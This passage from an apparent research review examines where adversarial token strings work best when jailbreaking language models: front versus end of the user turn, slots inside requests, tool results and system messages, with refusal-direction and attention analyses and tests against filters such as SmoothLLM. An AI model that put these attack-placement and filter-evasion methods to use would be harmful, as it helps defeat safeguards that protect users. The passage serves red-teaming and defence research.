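Only Mistral's gap is clearly larger than sampling error, and it favours the end. Qwen's gap favours the front and is barely statistically significant by the usual threshold. But even if position made no difference on any of the five models, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one gap reaching significance. The other three gaps could easily be due to chance. The figures support Eddoubi and colleagues' conclusion that neither position is consistently better. They give much weaker support to the idea that each model has its own best position, since that depends mainly on the Qwen result being real.

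Eddoubi and colleagues don't report how many tokens they optimized or how many steps the searches took. If both searches ran for the same number of steps, the one that optimized tokens at the front used more computation and still did slightly worse on average, at 52% against 56%.

They also report a second success rate, labelled "Both", which is often much higher. It counts a success if the finished string works at either the front or the end. On Vicuna, this raised the rate for strings optimized for the front from 83% to 99%. They argue that testing a string in only one position underestimates the danger, which is true for an attacker who can try both. But "Both" allows two attempts, and a second attempt of any kind would probably have helped. Two independent attempts with an 83% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time. To show that the change of position itself caused the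 increase, they would have to compare it with trying a second string optimized for the original position.

The extra attempt also explains why the front appears to overtake the end on two models. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that on Vicuna and DeepSeek, the end does better with one attempt but the front does better with two. With two attempts, the success rates for the front and the end are 99% and 97% on Vicuna, and 15% and 12% on DeepSeek, a difference of two or three requests out of 100.

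An adversarial string can work in a position it wasn't optimized for. In one published example, a string optimized for the front of the prompt failed there but worked at the end. In another, a suffix failed at the end but worked at the front. The model's reply in the second example treated part of the string as a garbled reference to a document, included a question about its meaning, and then complied with the harmful request.

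### What strings from other models reveal

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested every string on the four models it was not optimized for. Their cross-model table gives only the "Both" rate and the number of points gained from the second position. Subtracting that gain from the "Both" rate gives the rate for the original position. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for strings optimized and tested at the front of the user turn, and the second is for strings optimized and tested at the end.

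| Optimized on | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Mistral | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% / 11% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 33% | 0% / 0% | 53% / 25% |
| Qwen | 21% / 19% | 60% / 45% | 43% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 48% / 15% |
| Mistral | 3% / 11% | 0% / 1% | 71% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 52% / 19% |
| Llama-2 | 13% / 20% | 0% / 4% | 36% / 44% | 35% / 40% | 54% / 24% |
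| Vicuna | 9% / 10% | 1% / 1% | 25% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 83% / 91% |

The front has a large advantage only in the Vicuna column. Strings from each of the other four models worked on Vicuna about two to three times as often at the front as at the end, and these gaps are far too big to be sampling error. Vicuna's own strings did somewhat better at the end. In the other four columns, strings from other models usually did about equally well in both positions, with a slight tendency to do better at the end.

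In the Vicuna column, front strings have nearly the same success rate whichever model they came from, between 48% and 54%. The source model should make more difference if these strings carried over something the search had learned, so the column may not mean that front strings transfer better. The moved suffixes also support this reading. Suffixes from the other models that failed at the end of Vicuna's user turn often worked when moved to the front, which added between 36 and 49 points to the success rate. Suffixes from those models therefore worked at the front at least that often, although nobody had optimized them for that position.

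A simpler explanation is that Vicuna often fails to refuse when almost any gibberish comes before the request. Eddoubi and colleagues report no control with random tokens in the same position, which would test this directly, or with no added string, which would show how many of the requests Vicuna answers anyway.

Strings optimized on other models can roughly substitute for random ones, although some of them may transfer. On Vicuna, they worked on average 52% of the time at the front of the user turn and 21% at the end. Optimizing on Vicuna itself raised these rates to 83% and 91%, a gain of 31 points at the front and 70 at the end. Gibberish in general seems to have more effect at the front of Vicuna's user turn, while optimization adds more at the end.

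The same comparison raises doubts about the DeepSeek result. Strings optimized on DeepSeek worked 10% and 11% of the time in the two positions, no better than strings from other models, and those from Qwen worked about twice as often. The search may have achieved nothing on DeepSeek in either position, in which case the near-tie is not evidence of where optimized tokens work best. On Qwen and Llama-2, strings from other models almost never worked, so the success of the models' own strings must come from the search. The front position's lead on Qwen may be chance, but it is unlikely to be an effect of gibberish in general.

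### Attention misses much of what a front string does

Eddoubi and colleagues also looked at how the tokens of the answer draw on the rest of the prompt in successful attacks. Let $W^{(\ell)}_{i,j}$ be the attention weight in layer $\ell$ from answer token $i$ to prompt token $j$, meaning how strongly the model draws on $j$ when it processes $i$. For a set $S$ of prompt tokens and the set $O$ of answer tokens, they averaged these weights:

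$$s_S^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|O|}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_{i \in O} W^{(\ell)}_{i,j}.$$

They calculated this score once with $S$ as the adversarial string and once with $S$ as the harmful request. For successful suffixes on Llama-2, the later layers gave more attention to the string than to the request, as earlier studies of suffixes had found. For successful strings at the front, most layers gave more attention to the request, and only some early layers gave more to the string. They report the same trend on the other four models.

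Causal attention lets a string at the front of the prompt alter the model's representations of the request tokens that follow it. The string can then influence the answer through those tokens, but attention scores measure this as attention to the request. Low attention to a front string is therefore poor evidence that the string had little effect.

### Slots inside the request

A user can also put adversarial tokens in the middle of a request. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) considers positions before the request's first token, between any two adjacent tokens, and after the last token, and calls each position a slot. A 14-token request therefore has 15 slots, and ordinary GCG uses only the last one.

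The first experiment was a small search over every position in 50 AdvBench requests. At each position, GCG optimized five inserted tokens for 100 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The position with the lowest final loss varied from request to request and was never the last one. The paper concludes that the end of the prompt is not always the most vulnerable place.

This sounds like stronger evidence against the suffix than it is. If a request has 15 slots and all are equally good, the last one should win about one time in 15, or about three times in 50 requests. The chance that it never wins is

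$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{15}\right)^{50} \approx 0.03.$$

With 20 slots, the chance is about 8%, so the result is some evidence that the last slot is worse than average, but not that it is much worse. Final losses also vary by luck between searches, and the lowest of 15 results will usually beat any one slot chosen in advance. It would help to compare the average loss in each slot with the average in the last slot, and to repeat the experiment with new random seeds to see whether the same slot has the lowest loss again.

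A more basic limit is that the scan measures loss, not answers. As the previous section explained, a string with a low loss can still lead to a refusal. Tokens inserted inside a request also change the request, and can split a phrase or even a single word. A model might then become more likely to produce the target string partly because the tokens obscure what the user is asking for.

### A score for choosing slots

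Searching every slot takes too long to be practical, so Jeong and colleagues wanted a quick way to predict which ones would work. They noticed that slots with lower loss tended to receive more attention from the template tokens between the request and the answer. Let $C$ be those template tokens, $a$ one of the $k$ adversarial tokens in slot $s$, and $A^{(\ell,h)}_{c,a}$ the attention from $c$ to $a$ in attention head $h$ of layer $\ell$ (each layer has several heads, which work in parallel). The slot's score is

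$$V_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell}\sum_h\sum_{c \in C}\sum_a A^{(\ell,h)}_{c,a},$$

where the first sum runs over the upper half of the layers. To calculate it before any search, they insert one probe token in every slot and run the model once, which takes about 200 milliseconds. They then convert the scores into shares,

$$\pi_s = \frac{\exp(V_s/T)}{\sum_u \exp(V_u/T)},$$

and divide the adversarial tokens among the slots accordingly. $T$ controls how evenly the tokens spread out, and they set it to 8.

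As an invented example, the request "Describe the sea" has four slots if each word is one token. If the slots' scores are 8, 0, 8 and 16, their shares are about 20%, 7%, 20% and 53%. With a budget of 20 tokens, four go at the front, one between "Describe" and "the", four between "the" and "sea", and eleven at the end. GCG then optimizes all 20 together. Most of the tokens in this example are still at the end, so an improvement over ordinary GCG would not mean that the end is a bad place for them.

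For most requests, the scores at the start of the search correlated strongly with those after 100 steps. Jeong and colleagues take this to mean that the vulnerable slots depend on the request and not on the particular tokens. But the scores would also stay stable if the model attended more to some positions than to others, whether or not those positions helped an attack. The score may also underrate the front of the request, because it uses the later layers, where Eddoubi and colleagues found that successful strings at the front get little attention.

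### Spreading tokens against keeping them at the end

In the main experiment, Jeong and colleagues compared 20 optimized tokens at the end with 20 spread by score. They used 50 requests and up to 500 steps. The search stopped at the first answer that GPT-4 classified as harmful, and people then checked those answers. The table gives the results for plain GCG, with and without the human check.

| Model | End only, human check | Spread, human check | End only, GPT-4 | Spread, GPT-4 |
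|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 82% | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 78% | 66% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56% | 82% | 62% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68% | 68% | 98% | 98% |

Spreading the tokens helped by 20 to 30 points on the three Llama models and by little or nothing on the other three. GPT-4 accepted nearly every attack on those other models, whichever placement they used, so the searches there left almost no room for an improvement. Jeong and colleagues also applied the method to four other optimizers and again found most of the gains on Llama models. Two tables in the paper differ by up to 16 points for some of these optimizers, so the plain GCG results are safer to rely on. (For the spread tokens on Llama-2-7B, the other table has 80% in place of 82%.)

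They repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which is more than most studies do. With human checking, ordinary GCG succeeded between 44% and 68% of the time, and the spread version between 70% and 86%. The figures for one of the seeds match those for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the experiment presumably used that model. The two ranges don't overlap, and the averages are 54% and 81%, so the spread version's advantage is probably real. Changing the seed alone moved ordinary GCG's success rate by as much as 24 points on 50 requests, so the 15-point gap for Qwen in the previous study, measured on 100 requests, could disappear in a second run.

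The human check showed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted an answer that was only marginally harmful, which ended the search before it could find a better string. In one published example, the model agreed to explain how to poison someone's food, then gave a rambling answer in which "Ubuntu characters" stood for the person, the food and the poison. A longer search might have turned such cases into real successes. The human-checked figures therefore depend on when GPT-4 stopped the search as well as on how well each placement worked.

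It is also unclear how much the slot score contributes. Jeong and colleagues compared ordinary GCG with tokens spread over randomly chosen slots, and report that successful random placements reached a lower loss faster. This comparison favours random placement because it excludes the random placements that failed. But if random spreading does nearly as well as spreading by score, the benefit may come mainly from breaking up the request. Separately, they tested 20 random tokens on Llama-2-7B and found that the tokens changed the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer more when spread by score than when placed at the end. This shows that unoptimized tokens inside a request disturb the model, but not that they make it comply.

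When one string has to work for many requests, the benefit of spreading its tokens depends on the model under attack. Jeong and colleagues optimized shared tokens and slots on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests, then tested them on 388 others, scaling the slot positions to the length of each request. On Vicuna, spreading lowered plain GCG's success rate from 70.1% to 63.4%. It also lowered the rate slightly for two of the other three optimizers and raised it by 12 points for the third. The spread strings transferred much better to GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, where plain GCG's rate rose from 3.1% to 50.8% and the other three optimizers also improved. On three newer closed models, neither placement succeeded more than 7% of the time. Averaged over all five models, spreading helped every optimizer, mostly because of GPT-3.5-turbo.

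The author of a system message could not use most of these slots, because they are inside the user's request, which comes after the system message. The finding that spreading the tokens out helps on Llama models therefore favors the user's side of the prompt, if it favors either.

### Position under input filters

Some defences change or screen a prompt before the model answers it, and these can be sensitive to where the adversarial tokens are. One version of Erase-and-Check deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one by one, and rejects the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. Jeong and colleagues found that ordinary GCG never succeeded against this filter, while a version that spreads its tokens through the request succeeded 52% of the time. The test's design almost guarantees this result, because the filter can recover the original harmful request by deleting the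 20 tokens that ordinary GCG added at the end, but not when the tokens are scattered through the request.

The spread version also did better against filters without that bias towards the end. When Erase-and-Check deleted tokens at random positions, ordinary GCG succeeded 24% of the time and the spread version 70%. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority result. Against its three variants, ordinary GCG succeeded 22% to 44% of the time and the spread version 76% to 86%. Jeong and colleagues suggest that when a filter damages some of the scattered tokens, the attack can still succeed with the others.

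The highest of these figures, 86%, is above the success rate without the defence. Jeong and colleagues explain that the filter blocked weak answers before GPT-4 could accept them, so the search ran longer and found stronger strings. Because this attacker optimized with the defence in place, someone who didn't know about the filter, or couldn't run it during the search, would probably do worse.

Spreading out the optimized tokens mattered against defences that delete or scramble parts of the prompt, but made little or no difference against four others. A filter that rejects improbable text stopped every attack with either placement. Results for the two placements were within two points of each other against RPO, which adds protective text of its own; SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its next token; and Llama-Guard-3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

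A string at the front of the user turn should also get past a filter that deletes only from the end, for the same reason. A string in the system message should too, especially if the filter examines only what the user wrote. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Eddoubi and colleagues tested this.

### Before and after an instruction in a tool result

Hofer and colleagues compared three placements before choosing the two-sided design described in the previous section. They kept the attacker's fixed sentence in the tool result and put 30 optimized tokens before it, after it, or split evenly between the two sides. They tested Qwen3-4B on office tasks involving email, calendars and files. The system message and the user's request both come before the tool result in the prompt, so none of the three placements is near the front.

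| Position of the 30 tokens | Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All before the sentence | about 8% | about 20% |
| All after the sentence | about 3% | about 10% |
| Half on each side | about 14% | about 35% |

This test meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than the other two. All versions had the same number of tokens, and a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, so no judge had to interpret an answer. The bare sentence almost never worked on these office tasks, so the differences don't come from instructions the agent would have followed anyway. The study also tested random tokens as a control, but only on both sides of the sentence, so the effect of 30 random tokens on one side alone is unknown.

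The main weakness is the small sample. The study used 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from this set of tasks, so the last column corresponds to about four, two and seven combinations. "Before" therefore leads "after" by only about two combinations. The advantage of using both sides is larger, and Hofer and colleagues considered it strong enough to use that design for the rest of the study.

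Causal attention may explain this result. Tokens before the attacker's sentence can change how the model represents it, and the model's representations of tokens after it can depend on its content. Splitting the string across both sides allows both effects. The Llama results from Jeong and colleagues fit this idea, since their method also divides the tokens among different places. But tokens on both sides might also help by separating the attacker's sentence from the calendar entry or email around it. The placement test can't distinguish these explanations.

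### Where the system message was in these tests

None of the three studies put its adversarial tokens in the system message. They differ in whether the prompt included a system message, so "front" does not refer to the same position in all of their results.

| Study | Where the tokens went | System message in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Front or end of the user turn | None described, only a single user message |
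| Jeong and colleagues | Slots in the user's request | None for Llama-2 and Mistral, default text for Llama-3.1, Vicuna and Qwen |
| Hofer and colleagues | Before or after a sentence in a tool result | Yes, with the agent's instructions |

Some chat templates add a short default system message when the developer doesn't write one. In the prompt formats that Jeong and colleagues list, Qwen's template includes the model's name and creator, and Vicuna's opens with a sentence about a helpful assistant. The Llama-2 and Mistral formats have only a marker or two before the user's message.

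If Eddoubi and colleagues also left the templates at their defaults, their front strings were almost the first tokens in the prompt on Llama-2 and Mistral, but came after a system message on Qwen and Vicuna. The first section described evidence that some models treat early text as privileged whatever its role. If that helped adversarial strings, those on Llama-2 and Mistral should have done better at the front. Position made no clear difference on Llama-2, and strings on Mistral did better at the end by 23 points. Qwen was the only model whose own strings did better at the front, and other text probably came before them.

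Results from two models can't rule out an advantage from being early in the prompt, and the evidence for such an advantage came from other models. But if a string in the system message does have an advantage on Llama-2 or Mistral, it probably comes from the role markers and the training associated with them, because these results show no sign that an early position is enough.

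## What measurements inside the model say about position

Success rates show whether a string worked in a given position, but not how. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record what the model computes at each token, or change those computations and see whether the answer changes. Changing a computation can show that it affects the answer, whereas recording it shows only a correlation. Researchers have done nearly all of this work on suffixes, so any conclusion about the system message is an inference.

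### Attention weights and the refusal direction

An attention weight measures how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. The weights a head assigns while processing any one token add up to 1. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the information drawn from that token may be slight or irrelevant to the answer.

The refusal direction describes the vectors themselves, which researchers call activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set $H$ of 128 harmful requests and a set $B$ of 128 harmless ones. For each layer $\ell$ and each template token $j$ after the request, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

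$$r_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_j^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_j^{(\ell)}(x).$$

If activations had only two entries and averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (4, 0), because the two averages differ only in the first entry.

They then intervened to test whether the direction causes refusals. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation $h$, at every layer and token, with

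$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r .$$

In the two-entry example, removing the direction turns an activation of (4, 3) into (0, 3). Removing it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction increased refusals. Gemma-7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, explaining that yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

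Arditi and colleagues considered only template tokens after the request. Among these, the most effective direction came from the last token before the answer on nine of the 13 models, and from a template token just before that one on the other four. This fits the idea that refusal forms at the end of the prompt, but the search could not have found a better direction anywhere else.

Researchers still use this method; *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But refusal now appears to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing too little and too much. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found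 families of directions that can each control refusal. A string that suppresses one measured direction may therefore leave others intact.

### Judging the request and deciding to refuse

A model may encode a request's harmfulness at one token and its own refusal at another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. When a model complied with a harmful request, its activation at the end of the request still mostly resembled those for harmful requests it had refused, but its activation at the last template token resembled those for harmless requests it had answered.

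Those resemblances are correlations, but Zhao and colleagues also ran interventions. Removing the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85% on Llama-2, from 96% to 59% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. In another test, they gave the models harmless questions, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asked whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing activations along a "harmfulness direction", taken from the end of the request, tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

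An attack could interfere with how the model judges the request, its later decision to refuse, or both. But only a string placed before the request can change the activations at the request's tokens.

### The path from a suffix to the answer

Arditi and colleagues studied how one GCG suffix overcame refusals in Qwen-1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, the refusal direction was strong at the last token and stayed strong when they added random tokens. When they added the adversarial suffix instead, the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The study covers only one small model and one suffix, which was chosen from 100 because it worked on many requests.

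In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested which later tokens a suffix must influence for the attack to work. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B from 300 GCG searches and their intermediate steps. In 1,000 successful attacks, they then blocked one group of later tokens from attending to the suffix by setting those attention weights to zero in every layer. The attacks almost always failed when the template tokens just before the answer were blocked, but only occasionally when the answer's own tokens were.

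Ben-Tov and colleagues checked whether the template tokens matter only because they lead the model to begin with "Sure". They supplied that opening themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, cutting the same connection still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, copying what attention had contributed at the template tokens in the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. It is weaker evidence about the suffix itself, because the copied material includes information from everything else in the prompt. Such a transplant can also apparently change behaviour just by disrupting the model. In a control in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of attacks that write the start of the model's answer, copying in an activation from harmful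 requests restored refusals completely, but so did copying in an average activation from harmless ones.

The cutting experiment is the best causal evidence on how GCG suffixes work, though it comes only from Gemma2-2B. It could hardly have found a different path, because only the template tokens and the answer come after a suffix, and the suffix's influence must pass through one or the other. A string at the front can also act through the request, which comes after it, and this experiment does not test that path.

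### Universal suffixes and a defence against them

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each one contributes at the last template token. Let $u_i$ be the vector that attention brings there from token $i$ in a given layer, added up over heads, and let $u$ be the total from all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in S} u_i\right) \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

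The scores for all the tokens add up to 1. In an invented example, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so the total is (4, 0) and their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Unlike an attention weight, this score depends on the size and direction of what attention transfers.

GCG suffixes had dominance scores over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55 (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62. The pattern persisted when dominance was measured only in attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't simply a by-product of success.

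They then added a term to the search that favours suffixes that draw more attention from the template tokens. Each suffix was still optimized for a single request, but the average share of all test requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This supports a causal role for attention, although the added term may also help the search in other ways.

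The defence reduces the same flow. While the model answers, it looks at the connections from the user's text to the template tokens, finds the 1% with the highest attention weights, and cuts their contributions to a tenth. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on sets of prompts chosen so that 60% of the attacks worked without it.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on MMLU, a knowledge test |
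|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The suffixes came from searches against the undefended models, so an attacker who ran the search with the defence in place might do better. The defence also considers only connections from the user's text, so it would not cover a string in the system message unless someone extended it. Even the extended defence might not stop a string that worked by changing the request's activations.

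### Attention during the search

*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tracked attention during a GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaging the last layer's attention weights from the answer's tokens to the system message, the request and the suffix. As the search progressed, the success rate and attention to the suffix rose, while attention to the system message and the request generally fell, mostly in the first 50 steps.

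This is a correlation between quantities that all change as the search runs. The drops in attention to other tokens add little independent evidence, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention the suffix gains has to come from other tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested the relationship by rewarding attention directly. Their method, AttnGCG, minimizes

$$w_t L(a) - w_a s_a,$$

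where $L(a)$ is the usual GCG loss, $s_a$ is the average attention to the suffix, and $w_t$ and $w_a$ set the balance. With GPT-4 as judge, the average success rate over seven open models rose from 64.3% to 70.6%. Individual gains ranged from 1 to 12 points on 100 requests, too few to establish most of them separately. But the rate rose on all seven models, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each was equally likely to rise or fall.

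The experiment shows that pushing attention towards a suffix can help the suffix work, but not that a string elsewhere needs the same attention. The drop in attention to the system message also provides little evidence about hostile system messages, because any system messages in these tests belonged to the defender.

### Optimizing against the refusal direction

A search can also target the refusal direction instead of a target string. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, did this with GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the direction that Arditi and colleagues had extracted from layer 14 at the last token. In the simplest version, which they call Single, the loss is the squared strength of the direction at that one place:

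$$L_{\text{Single}}(a) = \big(\hat r \cdot h_{\text{last}}^{(14)}\big)^2.$$

Negative drops the square, so the search favors activations past zero, away from refusal. Layer averages the squared strength over all tokens in layer 14, Token over all layers at one token, and All over every layer and token. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one suffix, which was tested on new requests.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard says unsafe | HarmBench says harmful |
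|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude from the first column that refusal is spread across layers and positions, though they allow that a broader loss may just guide the search better. An earlier abstract of the work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reported instead that suppressing the direction in one place worked better than suppressing it everywhere.

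The table supports neither conclusion well. Without an attack, 39% of answers contained no refusal phrase, yet neither classifier labeled any of them harmful. The suffixes rarely produced harmful answers, and whether All or Single did better depends on the classifier.

Using these losses to compare positions also has a problem. With a suffix, every term for the system message and the request is constant, so the All loss can reduce the refusal direction only at the suffix and the template tokens after it. Moving the string to the system message would let the search reduce it at the request's tokens too. Until someone tries this, the experiment can't show whether suppressing refusal at those tokens helps.

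The choice of models also limits what these studies can establish. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the suffix experiments that trace or cut information flow used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Cakar and colleagues used a faster search that blends token vectors. Its success rate, measured by the refusal-phrase test, fell from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 34% on the 4-billion version and zero on the 12-billion version. The larger model may have a different refusal mechanism, or the search may have been too weak. The findings are also harder to apply to newer models that reason before answering, because the reasoning comes between the template tokens and the answer and gives the model more chances to change its response.

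### Two routes from the system message

A string in the system message could influence the answer by two routes, and both may operate at once.

In the direct route, which Ben-Tov and colleagues found for suffixes, the final template tokens draw information from the string itself. A suffix is right beside those tokens, while a string in the system message is separated from them by the whole request, any later instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. Attention can reach any earlier token in one step, so distance doesn't block this route, but the string has to compete for attention with everything in between. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test how the effect changes with distance. If this is the only route, a suffix should usually have a stronger effect than a string in the system message, and the difference should grow as conversations get longer.

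In the indirect route, the string changes the request's activations, which then affect the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues showed that editing activations directly can make a model judge harmless requests to be harmful. An attacker would need the reverse effect. It is also unknown whether a string of real tokens could change the activations in a similar way.

Strings at the front of the user turn offer a partial test, because they could use either route. Eddoubi and colleagues found that successful ones receive little attention from the answer's tokens in later layers. This shows that a string can succeed without much of that attention, but it fits both routes. The template tokens could attend heavily to a front string and pass its influence on to the answer, whose tokens would then attend little to the string itself. Even for suffixes, cutting the direct connection between the string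 and the answer rarely mattered in Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiment. Eddoubi and colleagues also suggest examining refusal directions, which would help only if the measurements covered the request's tokens and the template tokens separately.

Front strings succeeded almost as often as suffixes on average, so their greater distance from the template tokens can't have been a severe handicap. But AdvBench requests are short, often a single sentence, so the extra distance was small, and these success rates don't settle the question either. A system message followed by a long conversation would be a much harder test of the direct route.

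Some causal evidence suggests that system messages can affect answers without using the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama-2-7B by editing its weights, then tested the model on harmful requests. It gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time with no system message, but only 22.6% of the time with Llama-2's default one, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. The edited model could not represent the direction at any layer or token, so the system message must have worked in some other way. A study that measured only this direction could therefore miss much of what a string in the system message does.

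When Qwen-7B was edited in the same way, neither its default system message nor Llama-2's made much difference. Across 12 system prompts, the success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points on Llama-2-7B and 6 on Qwen-7B. If this sensitivity extends to adversarial text, a string in the system message should influence Llama-2 more than Qwen. However, the prompts tested were readable and mostly asked for safe behaviour, and a model that responds to them may respond less to optimized gibberish.

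Repeating the cutting experiment with a successful string in the system message would test the routes more directly. If cutting attention from the template tokens to the string stopped the attack, the attack would need the direct route. If cutting attention from the request's tokens to the string stopped it, the string would need to act through the request. Each cut would need a control that removed the same amount of attention to harmless system text. The experiment would also have to block indirect paths through the role markers, which can pick up information from the string and pass it on.

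## Experiments on the system message itself

A limited search of the literature found no study that runs GCG or a similar token search inside the system role to overcome refusals. Eddoubi and colleagues moved the adversarial string to the front of the user turn, but not into the system message. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives the usual input as $[S, Q, X]$, where $S$ is the system message, $Q$ is the user's request and $X$ is the adversarial string. The search changes only $X$. Even when the goal is to make a model reveal its system message, the optimized tokens come after $S$. The missing experiment would drop $X$ and run the search on tokens in $S$.

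*PromptCOS* (2025) uses a greedy gradient search much like GCG on system prompts, but it is designed to detect unauthorized copying of a prompt, so it does not cover refusals. Other research on the system message has used readable text or tried to strengthen the message's authority over the rest of the prompt.

### The same attack under different system messages

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) kept the attack in the user turn and varied the system message. The attacks came from GPTFuzzer, a program that generates variants of handwritten jailbreak templates, so they were readable text. The three conditions were no system message, a short message telling the model to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and a long message prohibiting harmful content and asking for unbiased, truthful answers. For each of seven models, the study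 collected 300 attack prompts that succeeded under each condition, then tested each set under the other two.

The table gives the success rates for five of the models, as judged by a classifier trained on human verdicts.

| Model | Found with no message: tried with short / long | Found with short message: tried with none / long | Found with long message: tried with none / short |
|---|---|---|---|
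| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17% / 14% | 81% / 38% | 91% / 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% / 7% | 58% / 14% | 36% / 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 92% / 33% | 89% / 57% | 68% / 97% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% / 86% | 92% / 81% | 94% / 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% / 94% | 96% / 97% | 96% / 98% |

The two figures in each cell come from the same 300 prompts, so a large gap between them shows the effect of the system message. The effect was large on GPT-3.5 and the Llama chat models and very small on Vicuna. Attacks found under one message only partly transferred to another, and sometimes transferred much better in one direction than the other. On GPT-3.5, attacks found without a system message rarely worked once one was added, while most attacks found under the long message still worked without it. Searching under harder conditions may select for more robust attacks, although Llama-2-7B-Chat doesn't show the same pattern.

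Across all seven models, attacks succeeded less often with the long message in 13 of the 14 comparisons that tested it and another condition on the same prompts. The long message was also the only one that explicitly prohibited harmful content, so its length may not explain the difference. Adding a harmless system message can also make attacks more successful. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the attacks found under the long message worked 68% of the time with no system message and 97% with the short one.

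The study also tested paraphrases of the messages that kept their meaning and approximate length. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, only 29% of the attacks found under the long message worked under its paraphrase, fewer than worked with no message. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because an attack that worked once can fail on a second try under the same message if the model samples its answers. The results don't include a second try under the original message.

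An adversarial string in a system message could be just as sensitive to the words around it. That would be a problem for someone who publishes a prompt containing such a string, since developers may edit the prompt before they use it.

The study also searched for system messages that would defend the model. A language model repeatedly rewrote and combined safety messages, and the search kept those that let the fewest attacks through. With the best message, none of 700 test attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat succeeded. The search scored messages only on how few attacks succeeded, so a message that made the model refuse every question would also have scored perfectly. Still, system text clearly has a strong influence on whether this model refuses. Nobody has shown that a search can exploit that influence to make the model refuse less often.

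### A search that plants wrong answers

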